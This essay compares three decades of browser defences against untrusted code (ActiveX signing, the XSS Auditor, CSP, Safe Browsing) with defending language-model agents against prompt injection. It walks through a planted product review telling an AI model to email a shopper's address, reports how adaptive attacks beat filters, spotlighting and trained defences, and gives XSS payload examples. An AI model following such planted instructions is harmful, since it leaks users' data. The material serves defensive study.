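# Browser security as a precedent for systems that must execute untrusted input

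## The problem of running untrusted input

Nearly all web pages contain programs, which the browser runs on the user's computer. The user did not choose these programs and usually doesn't know who wrote them, and some were written by criminals. The main defense, which browser makers have developed over three decades, is to limit what a page's program can access. Browsers rely less on judging whether a particular program is malicious.

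Language models now raise a version of the same problem. These systems are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in response to text. Companies use them to build products that read web pages, emails and documents by unknown authors and then act on what they have read. Like browsers, these products handle untrusted input, meaning data or code from a party whose intentions the receiving system cannot know. Browsers have done this for much longer and on billions of devices, so they are an obvious place to look for a precedent.

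### What happens when a page opens

Mozilla's guide *Populating the page* describes what a browser does when someone types an address or clicks a link. The browser looks up the server's numerical address, opens a connection and agrees on encryption. It then requests the page, and the server sends back a file of HTML, the markup language of web pages. The browser starts parsing the first chunk, usually about 14 kilobytes, before the rest arrives. Parsing turns the stream of characters into a tree of headings, paragraphs and images that the browser can lay out and paint on the screen.

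The file usually contains a script element, a pair of tags with either a program between them or the address of a program to download. When the parser reaches this element, the browser stops parsing and runs the program, unless the page's author has marked it to run later. Mozilla's *&lt;script&gt; HTML script element* states that such scripts are "fetched and executed immediately before the browser continues to parse the page", so a stranger's program can be running before the rest of its page has arrived.

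No step in this sequence is a review. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic and confirms which server is at the other end, but it doesn't show whether that server's owner is honest. A criminal can get a valid certificate like anyone else. People sometimes mistake encryption for a review because of the padlock that browsers have long shown beside the address.

Not all the code comes from the site the reader chose, either. HTTP Archive's *Third Parties*, a survey of the web in 2025, found that more than nine in ten pages load something from a third party, meaning any site other than the one visited, such as an advertising network or a service that counts visitors. The median page made 83 such requests on a desktop computer, and scripts were among the most common things requested. Third parties also load other third parties. The median chain was three links deep, and the longest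 had 2,285 links. A site owner who adds one advertising script may be letting in code from companies they have never heard of.

### Why the web did not refuse strangers' code

Early web pages contained no programs. *JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020) quotes a colleague's recollection that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, opposed adding a programming language and wanted pages to stay purely descriptive. Netscape, whose browser was then taking over the market, decided to add one. Brendan Eich wrote the first prototype there in ten days in May 1995. Marc Andreessen, one of Netscape's founders, wanted the language to be so easy that anyone could write a few lines directly into a page. Netscape released it in a test version of the browser that September, under another name, and announced it with its partner Sun as JavaScript on 4 December. The finished browser shipped in March 1996.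 The next version of JavaScript, released that August, still consisted mostly of code from the prototype. This schedule seems to have left no time for a careful study of hostile scripts.

Microsoft could in principle have refused to run JavaScript, and it would have preferred its own language, Visual Basic, but according to Wirfs-Brock and Eich, JavaScript was by then too established to ignore. Microsoft's engineers ran development versions of Internet Explorer 3 against thousands of sites that used JavaScript, and wherever the result differed from Netscape's, they worked out what Netscape's browser was doing and copied it. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) points out that a browser is only as useful as the sites it can display, so users insist on compatibility with existing sites.

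In February 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (2000), a security warning service at Carnegie Mellon University, issued an advisory on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker slips a script into an honest site's page. It recommended disabling scripting languages altogether as the most effective protection for users, but conceded that this would remove functions that mattered to many of them. As a fallback, it suggested that users first reach a site by typing the address or using a bookmark instead of following a link, though it warned that this was no real substitute. InternetNews' *CERT Issues Advisory about Malicious HTML Tags* called the main recommendation "a scary one for those running commercial sites".

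Site owners ignored that advice, whatever individual users did with it. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of client-side programming languages for websites* (2026) put JavaScript use at 98.9% of websites on 10 September 2026. A careful person can refuse unknown code and put up with many broken pages, but a browser maker that wants customers has to run it.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and privilege

A script that follows the browser's rules can do a limited number of things, most of which affect its own page. The worst attacks begin when a page bypasses those rules. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its designers meant to forbid. An *exploit* is an input that takes advantage of such a flaw.

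Barth and colleagues give one example of a buffer overflow in the browser's HTML parser. The parser sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some piece of the page. If a hostile page supplies a piece that is too long and the programmer forgot to check the length, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. If the attacker has chosen those extra bytes well, the processor executes them as instructions. The attacker's code then runs inside the browser without any of the restrictions that JavaScript imposes. Security engineers call this arbitrary code execution.

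The harm that untrusted input can do depends on *privilege*, which is what the operating system permits a program to do, such as reading files, installing software or watching the keyboard. Older browsers ran as a single unit with all the privileges of the person using them, so a mistake in the code for decoding pictures could let a stranger read that person's financial records.

A program's *attack surface* is the set of places where an outsider's input can enter. A browser's is very large because it has separate code for HTML, stylesheets, several image formats and JavaScript, and all of that code handles data from untrusted sources.

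Reaching victims costs very little. Barth and colleagues put the total price of a domain name, a valid certificate and a machine to serve the pages at about $5. In an earlier study, they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors for about $50, or a fiftieth of a cent per visitor. These prices are from the late 2000s, but they show that the scarce resource in an attack is knowledge of a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet.

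### Vetting and containment

A system that must accept untrusted input can defend itself in two ways. *Vetting* means deciding whether an input is safe before the system runs or reads it. A browser does some of this when it checks an address against a list of known malicious sites and shows a warning page for a match. *Containment* means limiting what an input can cause, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Browsers do this through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one web address from reading another's data, and by running the code that handles pages in a separate process with very few privileges.

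If vetting passes a hostile program by mistake, that program gets the same access as a legitimate one. Attackers can often test variations in private until one passes, and for a few dollars they can register a new domain that isn't on any blocklist yet. Containment limits what a program can do regardless of who wrote it, so it works just as well against a program that nobody has seen before.

Limits on untrusted programs also restrict the harmless ones. If no web page could read the user's files, nobody could attach a photograph to a message in web-based email, so browser designers have to make an exception for files that the user picks. Attackers can try to abuse each exception. The software that enforces the limits also has vulnerabilities.

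### Three factors that multiply

In 2009 engineers on Google's Chrome browser divided the danger to users into three parts and had a defence for each. Sandboxing (restricting from outside what a process can touch) reduces the *severity* of a vulnerability, or how much damage an attacker can do by exploiting it. Fast automatic updates shorten the *window* during which users are running a browser with the vulnerability still open. Warnings about known malicious sites reduce the *frequency of exposure*, or how often users run into pages that would exploit the vulnerability.

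The engineers remarked that the benefits multiply, and one can take this literally:

expected harm = severity × window × frequency

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a successful attack costs a user $400, the user's browser has an exploitable hole on 20 days of the year, and the user opens a page able to exploit it once every 100 days on average, or 0.01 times a day. The expected loss is 400 × 20 × 0.01, or $80 a year. If a sandbox halves the damage to $200, the expected loss falls to $40. Quicker updates that cut the window to 10 days reduce it to $20, and warnings that turn the user away from half of the hostile pages reduce it to $10. Together, these three fairly modest improvements remove seven eighths of the expected loss.

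The formula treats the factors as independent, but attackers have good reason to act quickly while a vulnerability is open. If hostile pages turn up three times as often on those 20 days, the original loss is $240, and using the yearly average misses most of it. Attackers can also offset reductions in some factors more easily than in others. If warnings halve the number of victims, an attacker who pays a fiftieth of a cent per visitor can buy more visitors.

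The three also differ in what defenders must know beforehand, which explains much of the browsers' emphasis on containment. An update helps only after the developers have learned of the hole, and a warning helps only after someone has put the site on a list. Barth and colleagues designed Chrome's architecture for the case where neither has happened. They assumed an attacker who knows an unpatched vulnerability, owns a domain that is not on the list, and has already persuaded the user to visit. Measures that reduce the window or frequency of exposure don't stop this attacker, so the designer can only limit the severity of the attack.

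### Agents and prompt injection

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a search function, an email account or a payment form. The model produces a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Examining the hidden prompt problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopper who asks an agent to find the best waterproof Bluetooth speaker for under $100. The agent reads listings and customer reviews. Suppose one review praises the sound, then adds that any AI assistant reading the page should send the customer's name and home address to a certain email address "to confirm stock". A person would find this odd and ignore it, but an agent with access to email may send the information.

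This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which a language model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it only as data. The trade article warns of a milder form, in which a seller hides text that gets the agent to recommend or buy the seller's own product. Both forms work the same way. Dejan's *Prompt Injection*, a short glossary entry, explains that a model takes in its prompt as one stream of text, which here includes both the shopper's request and the stranger's review, and has no built-in way to tell a trusted instruction from one an attacker supplied.

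HTML uses a tag to mark where a program begins, so when a site lets a stranger's script tag into its pages, a developer can find the mistake and correct it. English has no equivalent marker to separate instructions from information. For example, a review that advises buyers to check the plug type before ordering contains both, and a good shopping agent ought to act on it.

The terms used for browser attacks apply fairly well to agents, though not perfectly. The attack surface is everything the agent reads, and its privilege is the tools and personal data it can reach. The exploit is a paragraph of plain language that takes no knowledge of memory layouts to write. But the vulnerability is closely tied to the model's ability to follow written instructions, which is what people want the model for, so it is harder to remove than a mistake like a forgotten length check. If no patch fully fixes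 it, the window stays open all year. With the invented figures above, a window of 365 days instead of 20 would raise the loss from $80 to $1,460.

This seems to strengthen the case for containment. If the software around the model will pass the shopper's address only to the shop that the shopper has approved, the planted review fails however cleverly it is worded. It is less clear whether the browsers' approach carries over, because browsers had an advantage that agents may lack. The code that draws a web page can do nearly all of its work without touching the user's files, so removing its access to them took away little functionality. The shopping agent, by contrast, has to read strangers' reviews to choose a speaker, and it needs the shopper's home address to have the speaker delivered.

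## Checking web code before it runs

In 1996 Microsoft offered web developers a way around the restrictions of containment. Its ActiveX technology let a page include a *control*, a program that Internet Explorer downloaded and ran automatically. According to *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book on web security, a control could draw an animation, search the user's hard disk or turn off the computer. A control written as machine code could do anything the user could, so safety depended on deciding which controls to allow.

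### Signed programs

Microsoft made that decision with digital signatures, in a system called Authenticode. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) describes the steps. The publisher runs the finished control through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short *digest* that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher then encrypts the digest with a secret key and attaches the result, along with a certificate in which a company such as VeriSign vouches for the publisher's identity. Internet Explorer decrypts the digest with the matching public key and computes a fresh digest from the file it received. If the two digests match, the file has not changed since the publisher signed it.

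By default, Internet Explorer refused unsigned ActiveX controls and let the user decide whether to run signed ones. A signing certificate cost an individual $20 a year and a company $400. VeriSign verified applicants' identities, and applicants pledged not to sign malicious code, but neither VeriSign nor Microsoft inspected the controls.

Java applets, the main rival, were also small programs inside a page, but they ran in a sandbox. According to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025), an applet could not access anything on the user's machine without permission and could open network connections only to the server it came from. The journalist Lem Bingley complained in *Software Futures* in 1997 that applets couldn't even save the user's work. By his account, Authenticode was supposed to restrain the developer instead of the code.

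Microsoft had a reasonable case for signing code. People already bought boxed software from companies they had never dealt with, trusting the name on the packaging, and a signature is harder to counterfeit than a box. Publishers would also have a reason to behave if users could trace them. Microsoft argued that sandboxes would always be too restrictive for many applications, and that published flaws showed they were inadequate alone. It called signing and sandboxing complementary and shipped both in Internet Explorer.

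*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes a flaw in how browsers enforced the rule that an applet may connect only to its own server. The browser looked up the numerical addresses of that server and of the machine the applet had requested, and allowed the connection if any address appeared in both lists. But an attacker who ran the name server that answered the second lookup could return the addresses of both the applet's server and a victim's machine inside a company network. The lists then overlapped, so the browser opened the connection. The researchers built an applet that used this flaw to run commands on another computer.

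Sun and Netscape could patch a mistake like that because the applet had broken a rule, but ActiveX had no such rule. In slides titled *Java Security*, Edward Felten of Princeton described the Java risk as hostile code breaking the sandbox and the ActiveX risk as users trusting too many programs.

### What a signature left open

On 17 June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, posted an ActiveX control called Exploder. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on machines that allowed it, switched off the power. By 23 August he had signed it with a personal VeriSign certificate. The signature was valid because McLain had published the control and nobody had tampered with it.

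Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) conceded that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent", but defended it on the grounds that users would know whom to pursue. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate. This had little effect at first, because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1. Supporters of ActiveX took the episode as proof that the system worked. Critics replied that McLain had acted openly, and that a less obvious control could have planted a virus.

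Accountability also requires evidence. Bingley reports an example from Felten in which a user accepts a control signed by X and seconds later finds the disk wiped. X's control may have wiped it, or a control from Y may have been waiting for three days, and any record that could show which one did it was lost with the disk's contents.

Even the identity on a certificate could be false. In March 2001, according to Microsoft, VeriSign announced that it had issued two certificates to someone who fraudulently claimed to be a Microsoft employee.

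Controls from honest publishers could also be dangerous. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, describes IntraApp, a signed control that let users start programs by clicking icons on a company's internal web page. The page specified where the control would find its list of programs. Any other page could load the same control and supply a different list, with a harmless-looking icon that ran an attacker's program. IntraApp had no bug, yet anyone who had accepted it was exposed. Ten years later, the CERT Coordination Center's *VeriSign Managed PKI Configuration Checker ActiveX control stack buffer overflow* (2007) describes a flaw in a control from VeriSign itself that might let a remote attacker run arbitrary code.

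Neither ActiveX nor Java applets survived in modern browsers. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer. Browser makers dropped the plug-in that ran applets, and Oracle removed the applet interface from Java 26, released in March 2026. Hopwood compared the two designs by asking whether each would be secure if programmers fixed every bug in it, which is a more useful test of safety than whether it survived. Hopwood concluded that neither would be secure, but judged ActiveX worse because a control either had full permissions or did not run at all.

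### Cross-site scripting

Signatures apply to programs that arrive as separate files. They do not protect against cross-site scripting (XSS), where the script arrives inside a page from a site the user has good reason to trust.

Suppose a shop's search page repeats whatever the visitor typed. A search for lamps puts `q=lamps` in the page's address, and the shop's server sends back:

`<p>You searched for: lamps</p>`

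Now suppose someone sends the visitor a link in which the search term is a small script. If the server copies the term without changing it, the visitor's browser receives:

`<p>You searched for: <script>alert("hello")</script></p>`

The browser runs the script and a box saying "hello" appears. This script is harmless, but the browser treats it as the shop's own, so a hostile version could read the visitor's order history or place an order.

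Lekies, Stock and Johns, in *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, call this *reflected* XSS, because the server echoes part of the request. In *stored* XSS the attacker leaves the script on the server, for instance in a product review, and every later visitor receives it. In *DOM-based* XSS the server may do nothing wrong. The page's own JavaScript takes text from an untrusted place, such as the address, and treats it as code. (The DOM is the browser's tree of the page's contents.)

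Each such flaw is easy to fix, but a large site may have many of them. Browser makers therefore tried to catch the attacks in the browser, without waiting for site owners to fix the flaws.

### How the XSS Auditor worked

Microsoft shipped the first built-in filter in Internet Explorer 8 in 2008. It searched the raw text of a page for suspicious patterns that had also appeared in the request. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) showed that this approach led the filter to flag a script displayed inside a text box, where the browser would never run it, and to miss real scripts written in an unusual character encoding.

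They designed a replacement, the XSS Auditor, which Google turned on in Chrome 4 in 2010. It waited until the browser had parsed the page and knew which parts were scripts. In outline, it did the following:

1. It decoded the request, undoing the substitutions that web addresses use for special characters, so that `%3Cscript%3E` became `<script>`.
2. It checked whether the decoded request contained a single quote, a double quote or an angle bracket. If not, it assumed that no attack was possible and did nothing more.
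3. Whenever the parser found a script, or an attribute that could start one, the Auditor searched the decoded request for the same text.
4. If it found a match, it withheld the script from the JavaScript engine. Later versions could block the whole page.

In the shop example, `<script>alert("hello")</script>` appears in both the link and the page, so the script never runs.

To estimate coverage, Bates and colleagues randomly selected 330 publicly disclosed flaws and confirmed that 145 were live, reflected XSS. The Auditor was designed to cover 96.5% of those 145, but this figure assumes that its code had no mistakes, and the researchers expected outsiders to keep finding them. They also warned that their sample favoured flaws that were easy to discover. Chrome's launch announcement, which Invicti quotes, admitted that the team already knew a few ways around the filter.

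### Why the filters were removed

Lekies and colleagues later found 17 flaws in the Auditor. One was in the opening check for quotes and brackets. On pages that insert a visitor's text into an HTML tag without quotation marks around it, an attacker could add a working script attribute using none of the four characters, so the Auditor switched itself off. The researchers also generated attacks against 1,602 real DOM-based XSS flaws and got past the Auditor on 81% of the vulnerable domains. DOM-based XSS was never the Auditor's main target, so this result overstates its weakness against reflected attacks.

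Google's own evidence is harder to dismiss. Eduardo Vela Nava, a security engineer whom the Chrome team had thanked in 2010 for help with the filter, reported in 2018 that engineers had found bypasses for every internal XSS bug that had triggered the Auditor, after a three-month survey. His statement, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities*, adds that the team had found no evidence of the Auditor stopping any XSS. It had also become difficult to persuade developers to fix a bug when the browser reported stopping the attack.

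The survey shows what skilled people could do when they tried, which isn't quite the same as what ordinary attackers did. *Why Was the XSSAudit Feature Removed in Chrome?* (2019), a blog post by a security practitioner, objects that bypasses worked only in very unusual circumstances and that the filter was a real nuisance to attackers. But an attacker needs to find a bypass only once and can do so in private. Eric Lawrence, in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, notes that a new version of Chrome took about six weeks to arrive, so a working bypass stayed useful for some time. (Filters that look for malicious prompts give attackers the same chance to rehearse.)

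Google might have kept the Auditor as a partial defence if its only problem had been missed attacks, but the false alarms were worse because attackers could cause them deliberately. The Auditor could detect that a script appeared in both the request and the page, but not whether the server had copied it from one to the other. The resulting false alarms broke some legitimate sites, such as editing tools that send a page's HTML to the server and get it back.

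In *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, Frederik Braun explains how to exploit the confusion to attack a page that has no XSS flaw. Suppose the page always loads a script called `security-libraries.js`. An attacker links to the page and includes that script's tag in the address. The Auditor finds the match and removes the script, so the rest of the page runs without its protection.

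From version 57, Chrome blocked the entire page whenever it found a match. This stopped attackers from removing individual scripts, but it created a way to read secrets. Say a bank's page includes a script containing the customer's four-digit code. An attacker's page loads the bank's page in a frame, a window embedded in another page, and adds a guess at the script's full text to the address. The browser prevents the attacker from reading the bank's page but reveals how many frames it contains. A blocked page contains none, so if the bank's page normally has at least one, a count of zero means the guess was right. Trying every possible code takes at most 10,000 guesses. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* notes that the attack worked only on pages meeting certain conditions, and that Chrome's developers closed most of the known ways to detect a block.

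In 2019 Chrome went back to removing individual scripts, which reopened the attack that Braun describes. Sepez (2019) told Chrome's developers in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*: "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Google announced on 15 July that it would remove the Auditor, disabled it on 5 August and took it out of Chrome 78.

Microsoft had already removed its filter from Edge in October 2018. An update that April had accidentally reversed one of the filter's checks, so that it examined navigation within a site and ignored links from other sites, which it was supposed to examine. Lawrence writes that while working on the repair, the team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits. Firefox never had such a filter. In *Intent to Remove*, Apple's Brent Fulgham (2021) announced the removal of the Auditor from WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and described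 its benefit as "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

### Deciding in advance what counts as code

The methods that replaced the filters specify in advance which parts of a page the browser may treat as code, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

The oldest method is *escaping*. Before the shop's server puts a search term into a page, it replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket instead of treating as the start of a tag. A script in the search term then appears as text and doesn't run. The server does this to every search term, even an innocent one like "lamps < $20", so it doesn't need to identify which ones are malicious. It is difficult to do this everywhere, and in the right form for each place, across a site that hundreds of people may have written.

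*Content Security Policy* (CSP) limits the damage when a developer forgets to check input or escape output. The site sends the browser rules about which scripts to run. In one common form, the server puts a new random value on its own scripts each time it sends the page, and the browser refuses any script without that value. An attacker who inserts a script into the page can't predict the value. The CSP standard describes the policy as a second line of defence, behind checking input and escaping output.

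Mozilla led the early work on Content Security Policy (CSP) in 2009, but Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) says too few sites adopted it to protect most of the web. Existing sites need substantial rebuilding to use CSP, and experts have to keep reviewing its rules.

CSP rules of this kind also leave a gap, because a DOM-based attack can misuse a script that the site has already approved. *Trusted Types* addresses this. Website Spec, a reference for web developers, explains that the browser rejects ordinary text at the points where JavaScript could turn it into code, such as the `innerHTML` command that writes HTML into a page. It accepts only specially marked values produced by the site's own checking functions. A security team can then review a few such functions instead of searching the whole site for dangerous commands. The protection depends on how well those functions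 check their input, and a function that approves all input provides none.

Google proposed Trusted Types in 2019 and shipped it in Chrome the next year. URIports' *Beyond script-src* dates Safari's support to September 2025 and Firefox's to February 2026, so developers couldn't rely on it in every major browser until recently. The same Firefox release added `setHTML`, a command that removes all but permitted elements from HTML before inserting it. In Mozilla's example, it keeps a heading and removes an image tag that carries a script.

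Tools for checking web code help only where developers use them, but Mozilla reports that XSS has remained among the top three web vulnerabilities for nearly a decade.

### Safe Browsing

Browsers still do some vetting. Chrome checks addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's list of sites that distribute malware or imitate other sites to steal passwords (*phishing*). Google (2024) reports that it reaches more than five billion devices. The list only reduces exposure to such sites, so the browser's other defences are just as strong when it misses one.

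Chrome used to keep a copy of the list of unsafe sites on the user's device and refresh it every 30 to 60 minutes. By 2024, according to Google, most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes. Even if Google listed such a site the moment it appeared, a browser that refreshed every 30 minutes had at most a one-in-three chance of updating its copy before the site was gone.

Since March 2024, Chrome has checked web addresses against a list on Google's servers as the user browses. To avoid giving Google users' browsing histories, Chrome converts each address into a hash and sends an encrypted fragment of it through a server run by another company, Fastly. Fastly sees the user's network address but can't read the fragment, while Google reads the fragment without learning who sent it. If the server is slow or unreachable, Chrome uses the older list. iDownloadBlog's *Google Chrome brings real-time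 URL protection to Safe Browsing* reported that recent improvements, including these checks, led Chrome to block 25 percent more phishing attempts.

The standard setting still recognises only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. A site can delay confirmation by showing an innocent page to Google's scanners and the real one to visitors. Users who choose Enhanced protection also get machine-learning models that assess unfamiliar pages, in exchange for sharing more data with Google. Their output is a guess about intent, much as the XSS filters' was, but the browser has few alternatives against phishing, because a fake bank page can ask for a password without using an exploit or exceeding the browser's limits.

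## Checking what a language model reads

Escaping works because browsers follow fixed rules about which characters start a script, so a server can guarantee that a browser won't run a stranger's text as code. The developer of a shopping agent would like a similar guarantee that the model won't treat a stranger's review as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that current language models offer no way to guarantee this.

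### No boundary between instructions and data

The title refers to an older attack on databases. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. If a website builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's input separately. The database treats this input only as a value, so it cannot change the command.

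A language model has no comparable gap. It processes its single stream of text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and the stranger's text both influence the prediction.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. They can make it rarer and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high for a task, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

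### Filters, markers and training

Developers have tried to recreate the missing boundary approximately, mostly in three ways.

A *filter* is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the main model, that estimates how much a text resembles an attack before the text reaches the model. If the score is high enough, the surrounding software blocks the text. Developers typically build a filter by training a small language model on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Filters are appealing in large part because developers can add them to any agent without changing the agent's own model.

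A filter has to judge text while knowing little about the situation. For example, a note might say that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. The wording would be the same whether the policy was real or the note was a trick to destroy the file. A filter strict enough to catch the trick will also block real policies. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If one review in 1,000 is hostile and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags about ten honest reviews for every hostile one it could catch.

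*Spotlighting* marks the prompt to show which parts the model should trust, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model how to treat each part. The model still has to interpret the markers itself. A related technique, *prompt sandwiching*, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't forget it. David C thinks marking is worth doing and notes that even simple tags around outside content can help. But these techniques mostly remind the model what the user wants, and an attacker can present the harmful action as a step needed to complete the user's request.

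*Trained resistance* adjusts the model's parameters to make it ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. The developer collects or generates examples containing such instructions and trains the model on them. The trained model receives the same prompt as before and doesn't separately check it for attacks, so any resistance shows up only in what the model writes and does next. Models trained this way are vulnerable to attacks unlike the training examples. Text that imitates the format of a developer's message has worked well against them.

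*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes most defences in use as probabilistic, meaning they lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out. How much they lower it depends heavily on who is attacking.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually test a new defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models, or run a standard attack program against it with little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a real attacker would study the defence first and then change the attack to suit it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks in this way to test 12 published defences.

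Three of the defences added text to the prompt, three trained the model and four used filters. The other two relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and if the model doesn't repeat it, Data Sentinel flags the text as having hijacked the model. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text and not from the user.

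The researchers tested ten of the 12 against prompt injections and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

All the attacks repeated a loop of proposing text, observing how the defended system reacted, and revising the most promising attempts. In the search attack, one language model rewrote past attempts, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and a program chose which attempts to rewrite next. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and the researchers updated its parameters according to what worked. A third method used the target model's internals to calculate which tokens to change, though the researchers tried it only on RPO. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes,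 watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

The team deliberately did not tightly limit computing power. Attackers facing a filter also saw its confidence score, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to evading it.

The defences looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, and Meta SecAlign, a trained model, reportedly let through 2%. The table gives the results for automated attacks adapted to the defences.

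| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
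| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

These are the shares of test cases that an attacker cracked after repeated refinement, so 95% does not mean that a single planted review would work 95 times in 100. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so these numbers are not a reliable way to rank them, for example to decide whether PIGuard is better than MELON.

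The human competitors did better still. They beat every one of their 40 challenges. On a subset where the team compared the two, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, taken together, 100%. (With hundreds of people trying, only one of them has to succeed.)

Data Sentinel shows that an attack can succeed without looking like one. The system's task was to judge whether a message was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to sort spam instead. The successful text described judging the tone as one clue in deciding what was spam, without telling the model to abandon its task. The model still returned the secret word.

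Criminals rarely get to see a filter's confidence score or spend freely on computing, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters usefully block unsophisticated attacks. But the search attack had a 76% success rate against MELON without any knowledge of how MELON worked. Attackers can also test their attacks in private, as they could against the XSS Auditor.

### Injection rates for 2026 models

The defences in that study were mostly academic, and models have improved since. AI companies now publish injection rates in *system cards*, the test reports released with new models. These rates mean little unless the number of attempts is also given.

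The security firm Gray Swan holds public competitions in prompt injection and builds a benchmark from the attacks that worked on many models. The benchmark covers writing code, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, attackers succeed against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives Astra's rate as 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of about 1,800 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic puts most other companies' models between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

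These results are excellent, but they come from a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on this weakness and also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each. For the latest card, Gray Swan built a stronger version, which trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column gives the results with Anthropic's filter added, which inspects the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

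| Model, with extended reasoning | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because outsiders seldom know the exact task an agent is doing and repeated attempts may get them caught. Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the weaker attacker's attempts but only about 9% of the stronger attacker's.

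The Fable 5.1 row includes results from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a separate classifier sends it any request that looks like dangerous cybersecurity work. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests were sent to Opus 4.8. Every successful injection was among those requests, and none was among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune, because the classifier chose which requests it got, and the ones sent to Opus 4.8 may have been harder. Users get both models, so the combined result is the one that applies to them. A safeguard against one kind of misuse passed work to a model that was more vulnerable to another, a side effect similar to the XSS Auditor's.

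The filter's effect also varied by model. It removed roughly four fifths of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 but about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Apparently, many of the attacks that got past Sonnet 5 also got past the filter. Anthropic writes that an attacker has to defeat its layers "independently". Two layers do multiply each other's protection if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds much less if both miss the same attacks.

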